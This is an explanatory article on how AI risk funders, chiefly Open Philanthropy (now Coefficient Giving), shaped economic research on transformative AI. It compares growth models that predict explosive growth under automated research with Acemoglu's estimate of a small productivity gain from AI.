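# Idea-based growth theory versus labor, institutional and skeptical economics in AI risk funding

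## The funders, the question they asked and the economics needed to follow it

Since 2015 a handful of philanthropies have funded work on the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe. They have supported technical research on making AI systems safe, work on how to govern them, and some economics, particularly studies of what would happen to the world economy if machines could do most of the work people now do. The best-known of these studies belong to growth theory, the branch of economics that tries to explain why economies get richer over decades and centuries. Their writers take seriously the possibility that output could grow ten times faster than it does today. Many economists expect far less. The two sides disagree about what AI will be able to do, but they also use different kinds of economics, which accounts for much of the gap between their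 answers.

### Who paid

The largest philanthropic funder of AI risk work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). When it announced its new name, it said that it had started working on AI safety in 2015 and had given more than $4 billion across all causes with Tuna and Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of the economic research appeared under the old name.

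Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a 2024 figure of $168 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of donors, puts the organization's AI safety giving at roughly $400 million in 2025 and about $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy is next on the list for 2025, at $60 million. These are best guesses from public information, and the 2024 and 2025 figures may not cover the same kinds of grant, but the gap between the two funders is too wide for any likely correction to change their ranking. If a question mattered to Coefficient Giving, its funding could sustain a small research field more or less alone.

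The question came out of the way Open Philanthropy chose its causes. It compared them on importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts) and tractability (how much additional money could help). Holden Karnofsky, who led the organization, applied the importance test to AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He proposed comparing a cause's most extreme scenarios, even unlikely ones, with the most significant developments in history. Most causes clearly fall short of those developments, but he thought AI might match them. He used "transformative AI" to mean AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

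Karnofsky also put at least a 10% chance on such AI arriving within 20 years. Karnofsky wrote that AI risk would probably have been a focus area without that belief, but would have ranked lower. So from the start the budget depended on estimates of how large AI's effects would be and when they would come.

### From a date to a growth rate

The 2016 definition was loose, and Karnofsky added a more detailed version with three ways to qualify. AI would qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive a new industrial revolution. It would also qualify if it could do, at roughly the cost of human labor, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its total wages. Finally, an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons would qualify if it became advanced enough to drive a transition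 as large as the industrial revolution itself.

Readers kept underestimating what the term meant. Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" was common and usually referred to something much smaller.

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) forecast when transformative AI might arrive, and warned that this staff forecast did not yet represent the organization's institutional view. She defined transformative AI as AI that drives gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, to grow by about 20–30% a year. GWP now grows by about 3% a year. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, her colleague Tom Davidson (2021) explained that at the top of that range,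 output would double every two or three years instead of every 20 to 30. For example, the first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983, and by 2021 some 3.5 billion people used smartphones; at ten times the pace, that change would have taken four years. Davidson called growth of this kind "explosive" and added that it would not necessarily be good for anyone.

In an interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Filan (2021) asked Cotra why one would define a technology by its effect on output. Cotra answered that the definition isolated what the organization cared about and avoided arguments over whether an AI would have feelings, or whether it would be one program or many. Cotra granted that this made the definition less concrete, and said that staff used more specific pictures of the technology when they discussed strategy.

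The interview is also the clearest account of how the date affected Open Philanthropy's spending. The most important threshold was a convincing case that the technology had a probability in the tens of percent of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If there was such a case, Open Philanthropy would move money toward AI from other existential risks, and toward existential risks from other causes. It could also spend in a more opinionated way, because it could guess which institutions would build the technology and perhaps even how. If the plausible dates had been 40 to 80 years away, Cotra expected more interest in slow-acting projects, such as work with high school students or attempts to influence political parties, and much less talk of AI.

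Cotra's own method used little economics. It started from estimates of the computing power of the human brain, worked out how much computation it might take to train a transformative model, and estimated when somebody could afford that much. This gave a probability of about 50% that transformative AI would arrive by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. (*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges a timeline centered on the 2050s no longer plausible and puts the mainstream range between the late 2020s and the 2040s.) But Cotra was forecasting AI that would make the economy grow by 20–30% a year, so anyone with strong grounds for expecting 3% growth until 2100 also had strong grounds for rejecting Cotra's numbers, even without knowing anything about computers.

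Davidson took up this problem, writing that if economic extrapolation gave strong reasons to expect about 3% growth for the rest of the century, that would rule out transformative AI in the same period. Economics therefore served partly as a check on a forecast that Cotra had made on other grounds, and partly as evidence of how large AI's effects could be. The check was fairly narrow, because the forecast could pass as long as economists had no good reason to dismiss 30% growth, even if they did not agree that it was likely. Davidson concluded that they had no such reason, and put the chance of AI-driven explosive growth this century at 10% or more. That estimate combines a chance of over 30% that human-level AI arrives in time with a chance of over one third that explosive growth follows if it does. Growth theory bears mainly on the second of these.

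The new definition was easier to test than Karnofsky's, and it also covered different outcomes. Suppose AI took over most paid work at the going wage while world growth rose only to 6%. This would meet the 2016 description, which concerned jobs and wages, but fall far short of the 2020 growth threshold. A total surveillance state with a slow-growing economy would also fall short. Because the threshold requires faster growth as well as capable AI, a forecaster can consistently expect very capable AI soon and "transformative" AI much later.

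The term caught on outside the organization. Trammell and Korinek (2023) used it in the title of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey for the National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates much of American economists' new work.

### The main works

Five works contain most of the argument. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (June 2020), Roodman fitted a curve to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE and asked what it implied for the future. Cotra's draft followed in September. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (June 2021), the long report behind the post already mentioned, examines what existing growth models predict once machines can replace workers. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (September 2023) reviews the arguments for and against explosive growth. In March 2025 their research group, Epoch AI,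 released *GATE*, a model that joins AI development, automation and growth in one simulation, with settings that users can change.

Roodman, Cotra and Davidson wrote as Open Philanthropy staff. The two later works are linked to Open Philanthropy through grants. Erdil and Besiroglu thank it for supporting their project, and its grant page *Epoch — General Support (2022)* lists a first payment of $1.96 million under "potential risks from advanced AI". The funder's grants listed in Epoch AI's *Our Funding* total about $13 million by March 2025 and nearly $48 million by October 2026. None of the listed grants mentions *GATE*, so its link to the funder is through general support. The totals don't measure spending on economics, since Epoch also builds tests for AI systems and tracks data centers.

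Erdil and Besiroglu tightened the definition of explosive growth slightly. They count a year only if gross world product exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Without that condition, an economy that collapsed and then recovered could qualify.

### The economic terms

All the growth models in this literature rest on a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. Take a bakery whose inputs are ovens and bakers. One common formula, which Erdil and Besiroglu use for the whole economy, is

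Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Here Y is output (bread), L is labor (bakers) and K is capital (ovens). Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling both the ovens and the bakers doubles output, just as opening a second identical bakery would.

The remaining letter, A, is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labor and capital combined. A better recipe or a better-planned night shift that gets 10% more bread out of the same ovens and bakers raises A by 10%. Economists use TFP to measure technology, meaning know-how rather than equipment. Roodman quotes an example from the economist Paul Romer. A century ago, people could make images with iron oxide only by using it as a pigment, but manufacturers later put it on plastic tape to record video. The material was the same, but the instructions for using it had improved. Idea-based growth theory builds on the fact that every bakery in the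 world can use the same recipe at once, while only one can use a given oven.

Diminishing returns appear when one input grows and the others stay fixed. If ten ovens yield 100 loaves an hour and the number of bakers stays the same, the formula gives 123 loaves with twenty ovens, 139 with thirty and 152 with forty. Davidson gives the example of laptops. The first billion good laptops, given to the workers who need them most, would raise world output, but after ten billion, another billion would hardly matter because nobody would be left to use them.

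A growth model adds time to the production function by describing how each input changes from year to year. The bakery can spend part of its takings on new ovens, so its stock of ovens grows when its output grows. Economists call an input like this accumulable. Bakers are not accumulable in this way, because selling more bread does not increase the population. A summary of Epoch AI's 2023 paper *Explosive Growth from AI* describes labor as probably the only key input that cannot readily expand along with the economy, and the funded work is largely about what happens if AI changes that.

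Growth models differ in how they explain improvements in technology. In an exogenous growth model, the source of progress lies outside the model, as if an improved recipe arrived in a bakery's mail every January, whatever the bakery did. Robert Solow's influential models of the 1950s work this way, with technology improving at a steady rate, say 1% a year, for reasons they leave unexplained. In an endogenous growth model, which Romer among others developed, progress comes from within, as if the bakery paid for a test kitchen out of its sales, so that higher sales bought faster improvement. In a semi-endogenous growth model, each improvement takes more testing than the last, so even steady progress needs a test kitchen that keeps getting bigger. The choice between these models matters a great deal for AI, because in Solow's setup no amount of extra wealth or research can speed technology up.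 Roodman remarks that Solow in effect built the desired outcome of constant growth into the model.

The last term is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* gives the example of a supermarket that installs self-checkout machines when wages go up. Suppose cashiers become 10% more expensive relative to machines. With an elasticity of 2, the store will have about 20% more machines per cashier, and with an elasticity of 0.5, about 5% more. If the elasticity is above 1, adding machines can raise output without limit even if the number of cashiers never changes. If it is below 1, the number of cashiers limits output, however many machines the store buys.

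The same number can describe how easily one task substitutes for another. In an example in *GATE*, workers divide their time evenly among all tasks, and then the labor available for a third of the tasks becomes infinite. With an elasticity of about 0.67, total output rises to only 2.25 times its original level, because the other two thirds of the tasks are done no faster than before. At Epoch's default elasticity of about 0.6, output rises to a little under 1.9 times its original level. Across the range users can choose, the gain runs from about 8% to more than sevenfold. A bottleneck is a task that limits total output in this way because it is essential and hard to improve.

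Growth economists use these tools to ask what makes output rise over decades or centuries, and they often model a whole country, or the world, with a single production function. Labor economists study jobs and pay. They ask which tasks machines take over, which new ones appear, and what happens to people whose work disappears. Institutional economists study how laws, property rights, politics and organized interests shape economic outcomes, including who can profit from a new technology and who can delay it.

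## How growth models with automated research predict acceleration

Most of the funded work on AI and growth uses a semi-endogenous growth model, in which research effort must keep growing for technology to improve at a steady pace. Economists adapt the model to AI by assuming that machines do some or all of the work that people do now. The result depends heavily on which work the machines take over.

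### The equation for ideas

The model describes technological progress in one line:

Ȧ = A^φ × X

A is technology, measured as TFP, and Ȧ is how much it improves in a year. X is research effort, such as the number of scientists and engineers. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is 0, a team of fixed size adds the same amount every year, however much people already know. If φ is above 0, existing ideas help and the team adds more each year. If φ is below 0, earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries, and the team adds less each year.

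The growth rate of technology is this yearly improvement divided by A, or X × A^(φ−1). When φ is below 1, that rate shrinks as A rises, unless X rises to make up for it. Steady growth therefore needs research effort to grow at (1−φ) times the growth rate of technology.

The standard estimate comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who in 2020 compared American research effort with TFP growth. Davidson reports that their data imply a φ of −2.1, assuming that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of new ideas. Since 1−φ is 3.1, research effort must grow by 3.1% a year for technology to grow by 1% a year. Once technology has doubled, a team of the same size produces about a ninth of the percentage growth it did originally.

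Research effort grew that fast in the twentieth century, partly for reasons that cannot last. Davidson cites a study that attributes 58% of growth since 1950 to the rising share of people working in research and another 20% to better education. The share of people in research cannot exceed 100%, and the United Nations expects population growth to slow, so the model implies a slowdown without AI. In one projection of this type, income per person grows by an average of 0.45% a year to 2100, compared with about 2% in the leading economies over the past century. Davidson therefore treated stagnation as highly plausible, alongside explosive growth.

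### Letting machines do the work

Suppose machines do all the research while people still make all the goods. Output is then Y = A × L, where A is technology and L is the workforce, and technology advances at the rate Ȧ = A^φ × K, where K is the stock of machines. With a fixed workforce, output grows only as fast as technology. Because the economy buys machines out of output, their stock cannot outgrow output forever. In the long run, a 1% rise in technology therefore supports about 1% more machines, while steady growth requires (1−φ)% more. Growth speeds up if φ is above 0 and slows down if φ is below 0. If φ is −2.1, steady growth requires 3.1% more machines for every 1% rise in technology, well above the roughly 1% that the economy can sustain.

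If machines make the goods too, then Y = A × K. Machines build more machines, and better technology makes each one more productive, so the stock of machines grows faster whenever A rises, and research effort grows faster with it. A very negative φ delays this acceleration but cannot prevent it, as long as the economy builds machines faster than they wear out.

The table shows the difference with a numerical example. Technology initially grows by 1% a year in every row, and research effort initially grows just fast enough to sustain that rate in every row except the second. The number of production workers stays fixed, and machines do not wear out.

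| Who does research | Who makes goods | φ | Technology growth after 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 3.1% more each year | People | −2.1 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| People, fixed number | People | −2.1 | 0.39% | 0.24% |
| Machines | People | −2.1 | 0.75% | 0.55% |
| Machines | People | 0.5 | 1.03% | 1.11% |
| Machines | Machines | −2.1 | 1.37% | 3.98% |

In the last row, output grows faster than technology because the number of machines is also growing. Output growth starts at 4.1% a year, reaches about 20% after a century and passes 30% in year 108. Around year 125, the equations give infinite output. Davidson responds to this absurd result by arguing that a model can be useful within a certain range even if it breaks down outside it, and that physical limits would take effect before output became infinite.

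With a φ of 0.5, automated research accelerates growth, but so slowly that the explosion takes almost five centuries. The sign of φ therefore determines only whether growth speeds up or slows down in the long run. How fast this happens depends on how productive the machines are and how much of its output the economy invests in them. AI chips are now multiplying far faster than the machines in this example. A sudden, large increase in the number of machine researchers would also raise growth temporarily, even if φ were well below 0.

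The formula Y = A × K assumes that twice as many machines always make twice as many goods, but in practice land or energy might run short. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for this by writing output as A × K^β, where a β below 1 means that each extra machine adds less than the last. Using the same evidence on how hard ideas are to find, they show that growth still accelerates if β is above 0.68, so doubling the machines must raise output by at least 60%. In a similar model by Davidson, the fixed input, such as land or energy, also holds back research, and the threshold rises to 0.75. Capital's share of income, the usual estimate of this exponent, is about 0.4 today, so machines would have to take over much more of the work that people do. Even then, a few essential tasks that machines could not do might limit output.

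### The argument from history

Davidson argued that something like the last row of the table has already happened, with people in place of machines. For most of history, a society that produced more food could support more people. More people had more ideas, which raised output again. Labor could accumulate, like capital, and growth sped up. It took thousands of years for the growth of gross world product to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%.

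This loop broke around 1880, when families in the industrial countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Extra output then mostly made people richer instead of more numerous. Growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating and has stayed near 2% per person since about 1900. If AI systems could replace workers, extra output would again lead to more labor. Davidson expected, by default, that acceleration would then resume.

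In Roodman's 2020 model, the expected growth rate depends on the size of the economy. The median forecast for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. The calculation extends the historical pattern and does not explicitly include AI. In a later version of the work, Roodman (2026) puts the median year of the explosion itself at 2047 and notes that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth.

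Forecasts of this kind have failed before. As Open Philanthropy recounted when it published the 2020 work, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population in 1960 and found that it became infinite in 2026. They dated the event, evidently as a joke, to Friday, November 13, which has now passed. Population growth peaked in 1968 and has since halved. Economic growth since 1960 has also been much slower than Roodman's model would have predicted. Davidson points out that such models typically imply that growth should already be about 7% a year. When Davidson adjusted a version to match the actual recent rate, it predicted explosive growth about 40 years later.

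Davidson reasonably attributed these misses to the models' assumption that more output leads to more people, which stopped being true in the period where the models fail. On this view, people should trust Roodman's dates only if AI that can replace workers arrives. That makes 2043 a poor forecast, but the misses don't refute the mechanism behind it.

Acceleration may instead have ended because ideas became harder to find. Davidson tested this by varying φ from 0.5, which fits the past 10,000 years, to −2, which fits the twentieth century. Across that range, growth accelerated if and only if labor was accumulable. This favors the demographic explanation, although the test uses the models in dispute. The result is also fragile at pessimistic values of φ. At −2.1, the old loop between people and ideas works only if landowners' share of output is below about 32%, slightly less than the high-end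 estimate of a third that Davidson cites.

The best independent evidence comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 compared five regions that had long been isolated from one another. Their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE exactly matches their ranking by level of technology in 1500. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of a match would be 1 in 120. But five regions is a small sample, and Davidson mentions another explanation for part of the pattern, which is that Eurasia seems to have had more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia did.

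### How much the automation premise explains

A model can also predict explosive growth without any new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu show this with an exogenous growth model in which technology stands still. They keep the production function from the bakery example but let the economy buy AI workers as well as ordinary machines. Growth then depends on what an AI worker costs and on s, the share of output that people save and invest. It exceeds 30% a year if the cost per worker is below

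$150,000 × s^(10/7)

The cost estimate assumes that AI software will eventually be as efficient as the human brain. At 2023 hardware prices, a rough figure for the brain's computing power, 10^15 operations per second, gives a cost of about $15,000 per worker. At that price, a savings rate of 20% is enough, which is in line with historical rates in Western countries. The result holds with delays of a few years in building the AI workforce, though growth is slightly slower.

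Davidson found the same in other exogenous models. In a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, computers take over all labor while their productivity doubles every two years, and growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year. Trammell and Korinek's updated survey of the field similarly concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, whereas automating research would add to the acceleration but might not produce it alone.

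Much of the prediction comes from the assumption that machines can replace people, and relatively little comes from the theory of ideas. Almost any growth model will predict much faster growth once an input that can be accumulated replaces labor. Economists who accept that assumption will find it hard to avoid predicting much faster growth within growth theory, while those who reject it have no reason to care whether φ is −2 or −3. The theory of ideas matters most if AI automates research well before the rest of the economy, because the prediction then depends on φ.

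### Rival theories

Within growth theory, second-wave endogenous models are a serious competitor to semi-endogenous models. Both are meant to explain why growth stayed constant in the twentieth century while the number of researchers multiplied. In the second-wave models, when a population doubles, so does the number of products it makes. Each product therefore gets as much research as before and improves at the same pace.

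These models' predictions under automation depend on why extra researchers go to new products. One possible reason, which Alwyn Young built into the first model of this school in 1998, is that research on any single product has sharply diminishing returns. Perhaps no team, however large, could improve a given production process by more than a few percent a year. Machine researchers would then make little difference. Machines that made goods would still multiply, and faster as technology improved, but the acceleration would be gradual. If technology could grow by at most 2% a year, the growth rate of the machine stock would itself rise by 2% a year and would take about 115 years to go from 3% to 30%.

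Research within firms could instead have increasing returns, as in a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto. Growth in this model would explode if new firms did not keep entering the market and spreading research more thinly. Davidson points out that under this model, a country that banned new firms and kept investing in research would reach infinite output in finite time. Private incentives to start companies would then do enormous harm. The model also implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, whereas in reality a few companies dominate many industries. If the model were right despite these problems, automated researchers who coordinated well enough to work on a small range of products could cause explosive growth without replacing any production workers. The second-wave school therefore allows for both slower and faster outcomes than the semi-endogenous school.

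Davidson gave a probability of about 75% to the view that population growth ultimately explains recent economic growth, as in semi-endogenous models. He gave about 25% to income per person in the leading economies growing at roughly 2% a year until 2100 even as population growth slows. Empirical comparisons of the two views often conflict, so these probabilities rest largely on judgments of plausibility.

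Another objection is that growth may not have accelerated smoothly over the long run. Davidson himself says that most papers on very long-run growth explain the industrial revolution as a structural change, rather than as part of the smooth acceleration in Roodman's model. In one of them, by the economists Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, scarce land holds back farming economies until technology is good enough for firms to switch to methods that need less of it, and growth then rises once. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has proposed a slower version, in which a single rise in growth lasted from about 1500 to 1900. Growth around the industrial revolution was faster than Roodman's model can easily explain, which gives some support to the structural-change view. The data for earlier periods are too poor to settle the question.

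If the step-change view is right, a larger economy is no reason to expect faster growth, and the dates from Roodman's curve are meaningless. The view implies no definite prediction about AI. Automation could be another step, freeing production from scarce labor as industry freed it from scarce land, and growth would then rise to a new level and stay there. Growth follows this pattern in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation without new ideas, where the new level can exceed 30%. Davidson replied to the step-change view that anyone who rules out explosive growth has to explain why there were steps in the past but will be none in the future. That is a fair reply to a confident skeptic, but it doesn't help estimate how likely or how large the next step is.

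### The 2021 probabilities

Davidson's report concludes with a 10% probability of explosive growth this century, the product of 30% and one third. This was a lower bound, and an appendix gives Davidson's own probability as about 30%. Both figures were far above what economists expected. In the survey of growth experts that Davidson used, every respondent thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. Davidson noted that the survey gave respondents no information about the long-run acceleration of growth or about advanced AI.

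Davidson's estimate of the first factor, the chance that human-level AI arrives in time, is out of date. It drew on forecasts ranging from 15% to 70% for the chance of such AI by 2080, and mainstream forecasts have since moved earlier. If its arrival by 2100 were treated as nearly certain and Davidson's second factor, the chance that explosive growth follows, stayed the same, the combined probability would be above one third. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. The second factor has not had a comparable update.

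### Evidence from AI research itself

In 2021, the case in which machines do research and people make goods was a thought experiment. AI companies now use their own models heavily in research, so economists have started to apply the equation for ideas to AI software. In this version, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Better software lets the same chips do the work of more or better AI researchers, which improves the software further.

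Papers in this literature usually report the return to research, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the notation used above, it equals 1/(1−φ). For the whole American economy, it is 1/3.1, or 0.32. If doubling software efficiency helps research as much as doubling the number of researchers, progress accelerates when the return is above 1, meaning φ is above 0.

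In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. This puts the return at about 1 and φ at about 0, on the dividing line. The difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly in software than in the economy as a whole. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research nonprofit Forethought was more optimistic about acceleration, judging that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing. But Forethought measured effort by the number of human researchers, while Cunningham and colleagues also count the chips used for experiments.

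A return of 1 is enough only if better software adds that much research effort. Cunningham and colleagues test this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, the next doubling requires twice the research effort, so those 4.5 points have to double the effort, which is roughly 15% more research per point.

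The observed figure is lower. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, the score of Anthropic's models rose 16 points. Estimates from early 2025 had not shown a clear productivity gain from AI, but in 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

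Their conclusion depends on some very uncertain inputs. They use a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold. If the tenfold figure is right, then other things equal, the requirement falls to about 7% per point, and 9% would be enough. But they think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and doubling over 16 points would be only about 4% per point. The available data are therefore not enough to determine whether AI research meets the requirement.

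The evidence is clearer that AI's role in research is growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic researchers compared human and AI decisions about what to do next in a project, Claude Mythos Preview chose better than the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. But lines of code are a poor measure of scientific progress. A larger research budget for AI also means research effort is growing faster, which lowers the estimated return unless software progress speeds up as well.

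The software loop is also only one of several feedback loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the semi-endogenous growth model to many research sectors, where progress in one speeds up research in others. Better software speeds up chip design, for example, and better chips speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single loop is strong enough alone. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. This is consistent with the findings of Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper Halperin also co-wrote, because they measure the partial automation of 2026, while the simulation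 starts from complete automation of software research.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops, considered alone, would sustain acceleration once AI has automated the relevant work. The estimates are roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The software loop could still move fastest because it doesn't require new factories. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated a 60% chance that the software loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into one.

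All these calculations extend the equation far beyond the conditions that produced the data. The standard models' treatment of X is one doubtful step, because they assume that each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, no matter how many researchers there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because researchers can divide a problem into only so many parts that are useful to work on at once. It still predicts that automated research would probably lead to a technological explosion. This limit resembles Young's assumption about work on a single product, and if it were severe enough, growth would accelerate gradually, as in Young's model.

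φ may not stay constant either. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that the return to software research must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits. A software explosion would then end by itself, possibly after a very large gain. Training compute could stop it earlier. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones, with efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale. If new algorithms pay off mainly on ever larger runs, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would eventually stall.

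An acceleration in AI research might also have little effect on economic growth at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve AI software from the broad ones that raise output, and the software loop needs only the narrow ones. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, concentrated in software, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer. So far, AI has had little effect on ordinary businesses. They cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

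## Acemoglu's estimate of a small productivity gain

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), estimated how much the AI tools of the early 2020s would save the businesses that use them, whereas the funded growth models work out what would follow if machines could replace people. He released a draft in April 2024, six months before he shared the Nobel prize in economics for research on political institutions and growth. The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), puts the total gain in TFP over ten years at no more than 0.66%. This figure is the product of four numbers, so it is easy to see which assumptions would have to change to get a different answer.

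### Hulten's theorem

Suppose slicing and wrapping make up 5% of a bakery's costs, and a new machine cuts that cost by 20%. The bakery's total costs fall by 1%, which is 5% times 20%. Economist Charles Hulten's 1978 theorem extends this arithmetic to a whole economy. When one activity becomes slightly more productive, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the size of the improvement times the activity's weight in the economy. In Acemoglu's version, the activities are tasks, and the TFP gain is the share of GDP that comes from the affected tasks times the average cost saving on them.

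The formula doesn't include the elasticity of substitution, which had a large effect in the earlier examples, because a small change in costs leaves little to gain from reallocating workers who were already well assigned. When slicing becomes cheaper, for example, the bakery can sell more sliced bread and move staff to wherever they are now most useful. If it had already assigned its staff well, the last worker at the slicer was worth about as much there as at the ovens, so moving a few people gains almost nothing. The theorem therefore requires that the change be small and that the economy start out close to efficient.

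### The four inputs

MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* (2024), a news article about Acemoglu's work, gives the sources of his main inputs. A 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania found that about 20% of the tasks in American jobs might be exposed to AI, meaning that AI could help substantially with them. Automating some of those tasks would cost more than it saved. Acemoglu put the share worth automating within ten years at 23%, a figure from a 2024 study by researchers at MIT FutureTech, the Productivity Institute and IBM. Multiplying the two percentages gives 4.6% of all tasks.

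The 23% figure is probably the weakest input. It comes from a study of computer vision, which lets software inspect a product or read an X-ray, and Acemoglu applied it to every kind of exposed task. A business often has to adapt a vision system to each new job, while an office worker can use one chatbot for dozens. That suggests the figure is too low for language models, but not by how much.

The other two inputs determine how much each task saves. In experiments that gave AI tools to some workers and not to others, the tools cut labor costs by about 27% on average. Labor accounts for only 53.5% of the cost of the exposed tasks, so the saving on their full cost is about 14%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool from a research center that Acemoglu helps direct, lays out the full calculation:

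0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

The workers in the experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and Acemoglu assumed that the savings they achieved would hold for a decade.

He then argued that even 0.66% might be too high. The experiments mostly tested tasks that are easy to learn, where anyone can tell whether the result is good. Later uses of AI will include harder tasks, where the right decision depends on context and a model has no objective measure of success to learn from. Allowing for these tasks lowers the estimate to less than 0.53%. With the other inputs unchanged, this is equivalent to cutting the average labor cost saving from 27% to about 22%. The April 2024 draft had 0.71% and 0.55% instead of 0.66% and 0.53%, and people still quote the older numbers.

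GDP should rise by more than TFP, because higher productivity makes more investment worthwhile. MIT's article gives a range of 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade. Acemoglu considers TFP a better guide to how much consumers gain, since people must give up some consumption to pay for the investment. *Markets have overestimated AI-driven productivity gains, says MIT economist* (Acemoglu 2024) puts recent American TFP growth at around 0.5% a year. Ten years of AI would therefore add about as much to TFP as the economy already gains every 16 months. Acemoglu wrote that such a contribution would be welcome but not transformative.

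### The same formula with larger inputs

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got a gain about ten times as large. The table compares their inputs with Acemoglu's and also shows three variations on his.

| Inputs | Exposed tasks | Worth automating | Saving in labor costs | Labor share | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% |
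| Acemoglu, but work goes ten times as fast | 20% | 23% | 90% | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| Acemoglu, but all exposed tasks are worth automating | 20% | 100% | 27% | 53.5% | 2.9% |
| Both changes | 20% | 100% | 90% | 53.5% | 9.6% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel assume three times as many exposed tasks as Acemoglu does, about twice the share worth automating and one and a half times the saving. None of these assumptions is extreme, but the differences multiply. Acemoglu's result is small because he chose cautiously at each step. Some evidence supported each choice in early 2024, but together the choices imply that AI affects less than a twentieth of the economy.

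The number of exposed tasks also limits the productivity gain. If AI did all the labor in Acemoglu's exposed tasks for free, the formula would give a gain of 10.7%, or about one percentage point a year. Better performance on the same tasks therefore can't produce anything like explosive growth, which would require AI to take over many more kinds of work.

Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, compares Acemoglu's estimate with one based on Anthropic's usage data. Both are based on the assumption that AI affects work that accounts for 18–20% of total wages. But the estimate from usage data is 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, while Acemoglu's is 0.06. Adhikari attributes the gap to the speedup from AI, which is 1.2 to 1.6 times in experiments and 9 to 12 times in the usage data.

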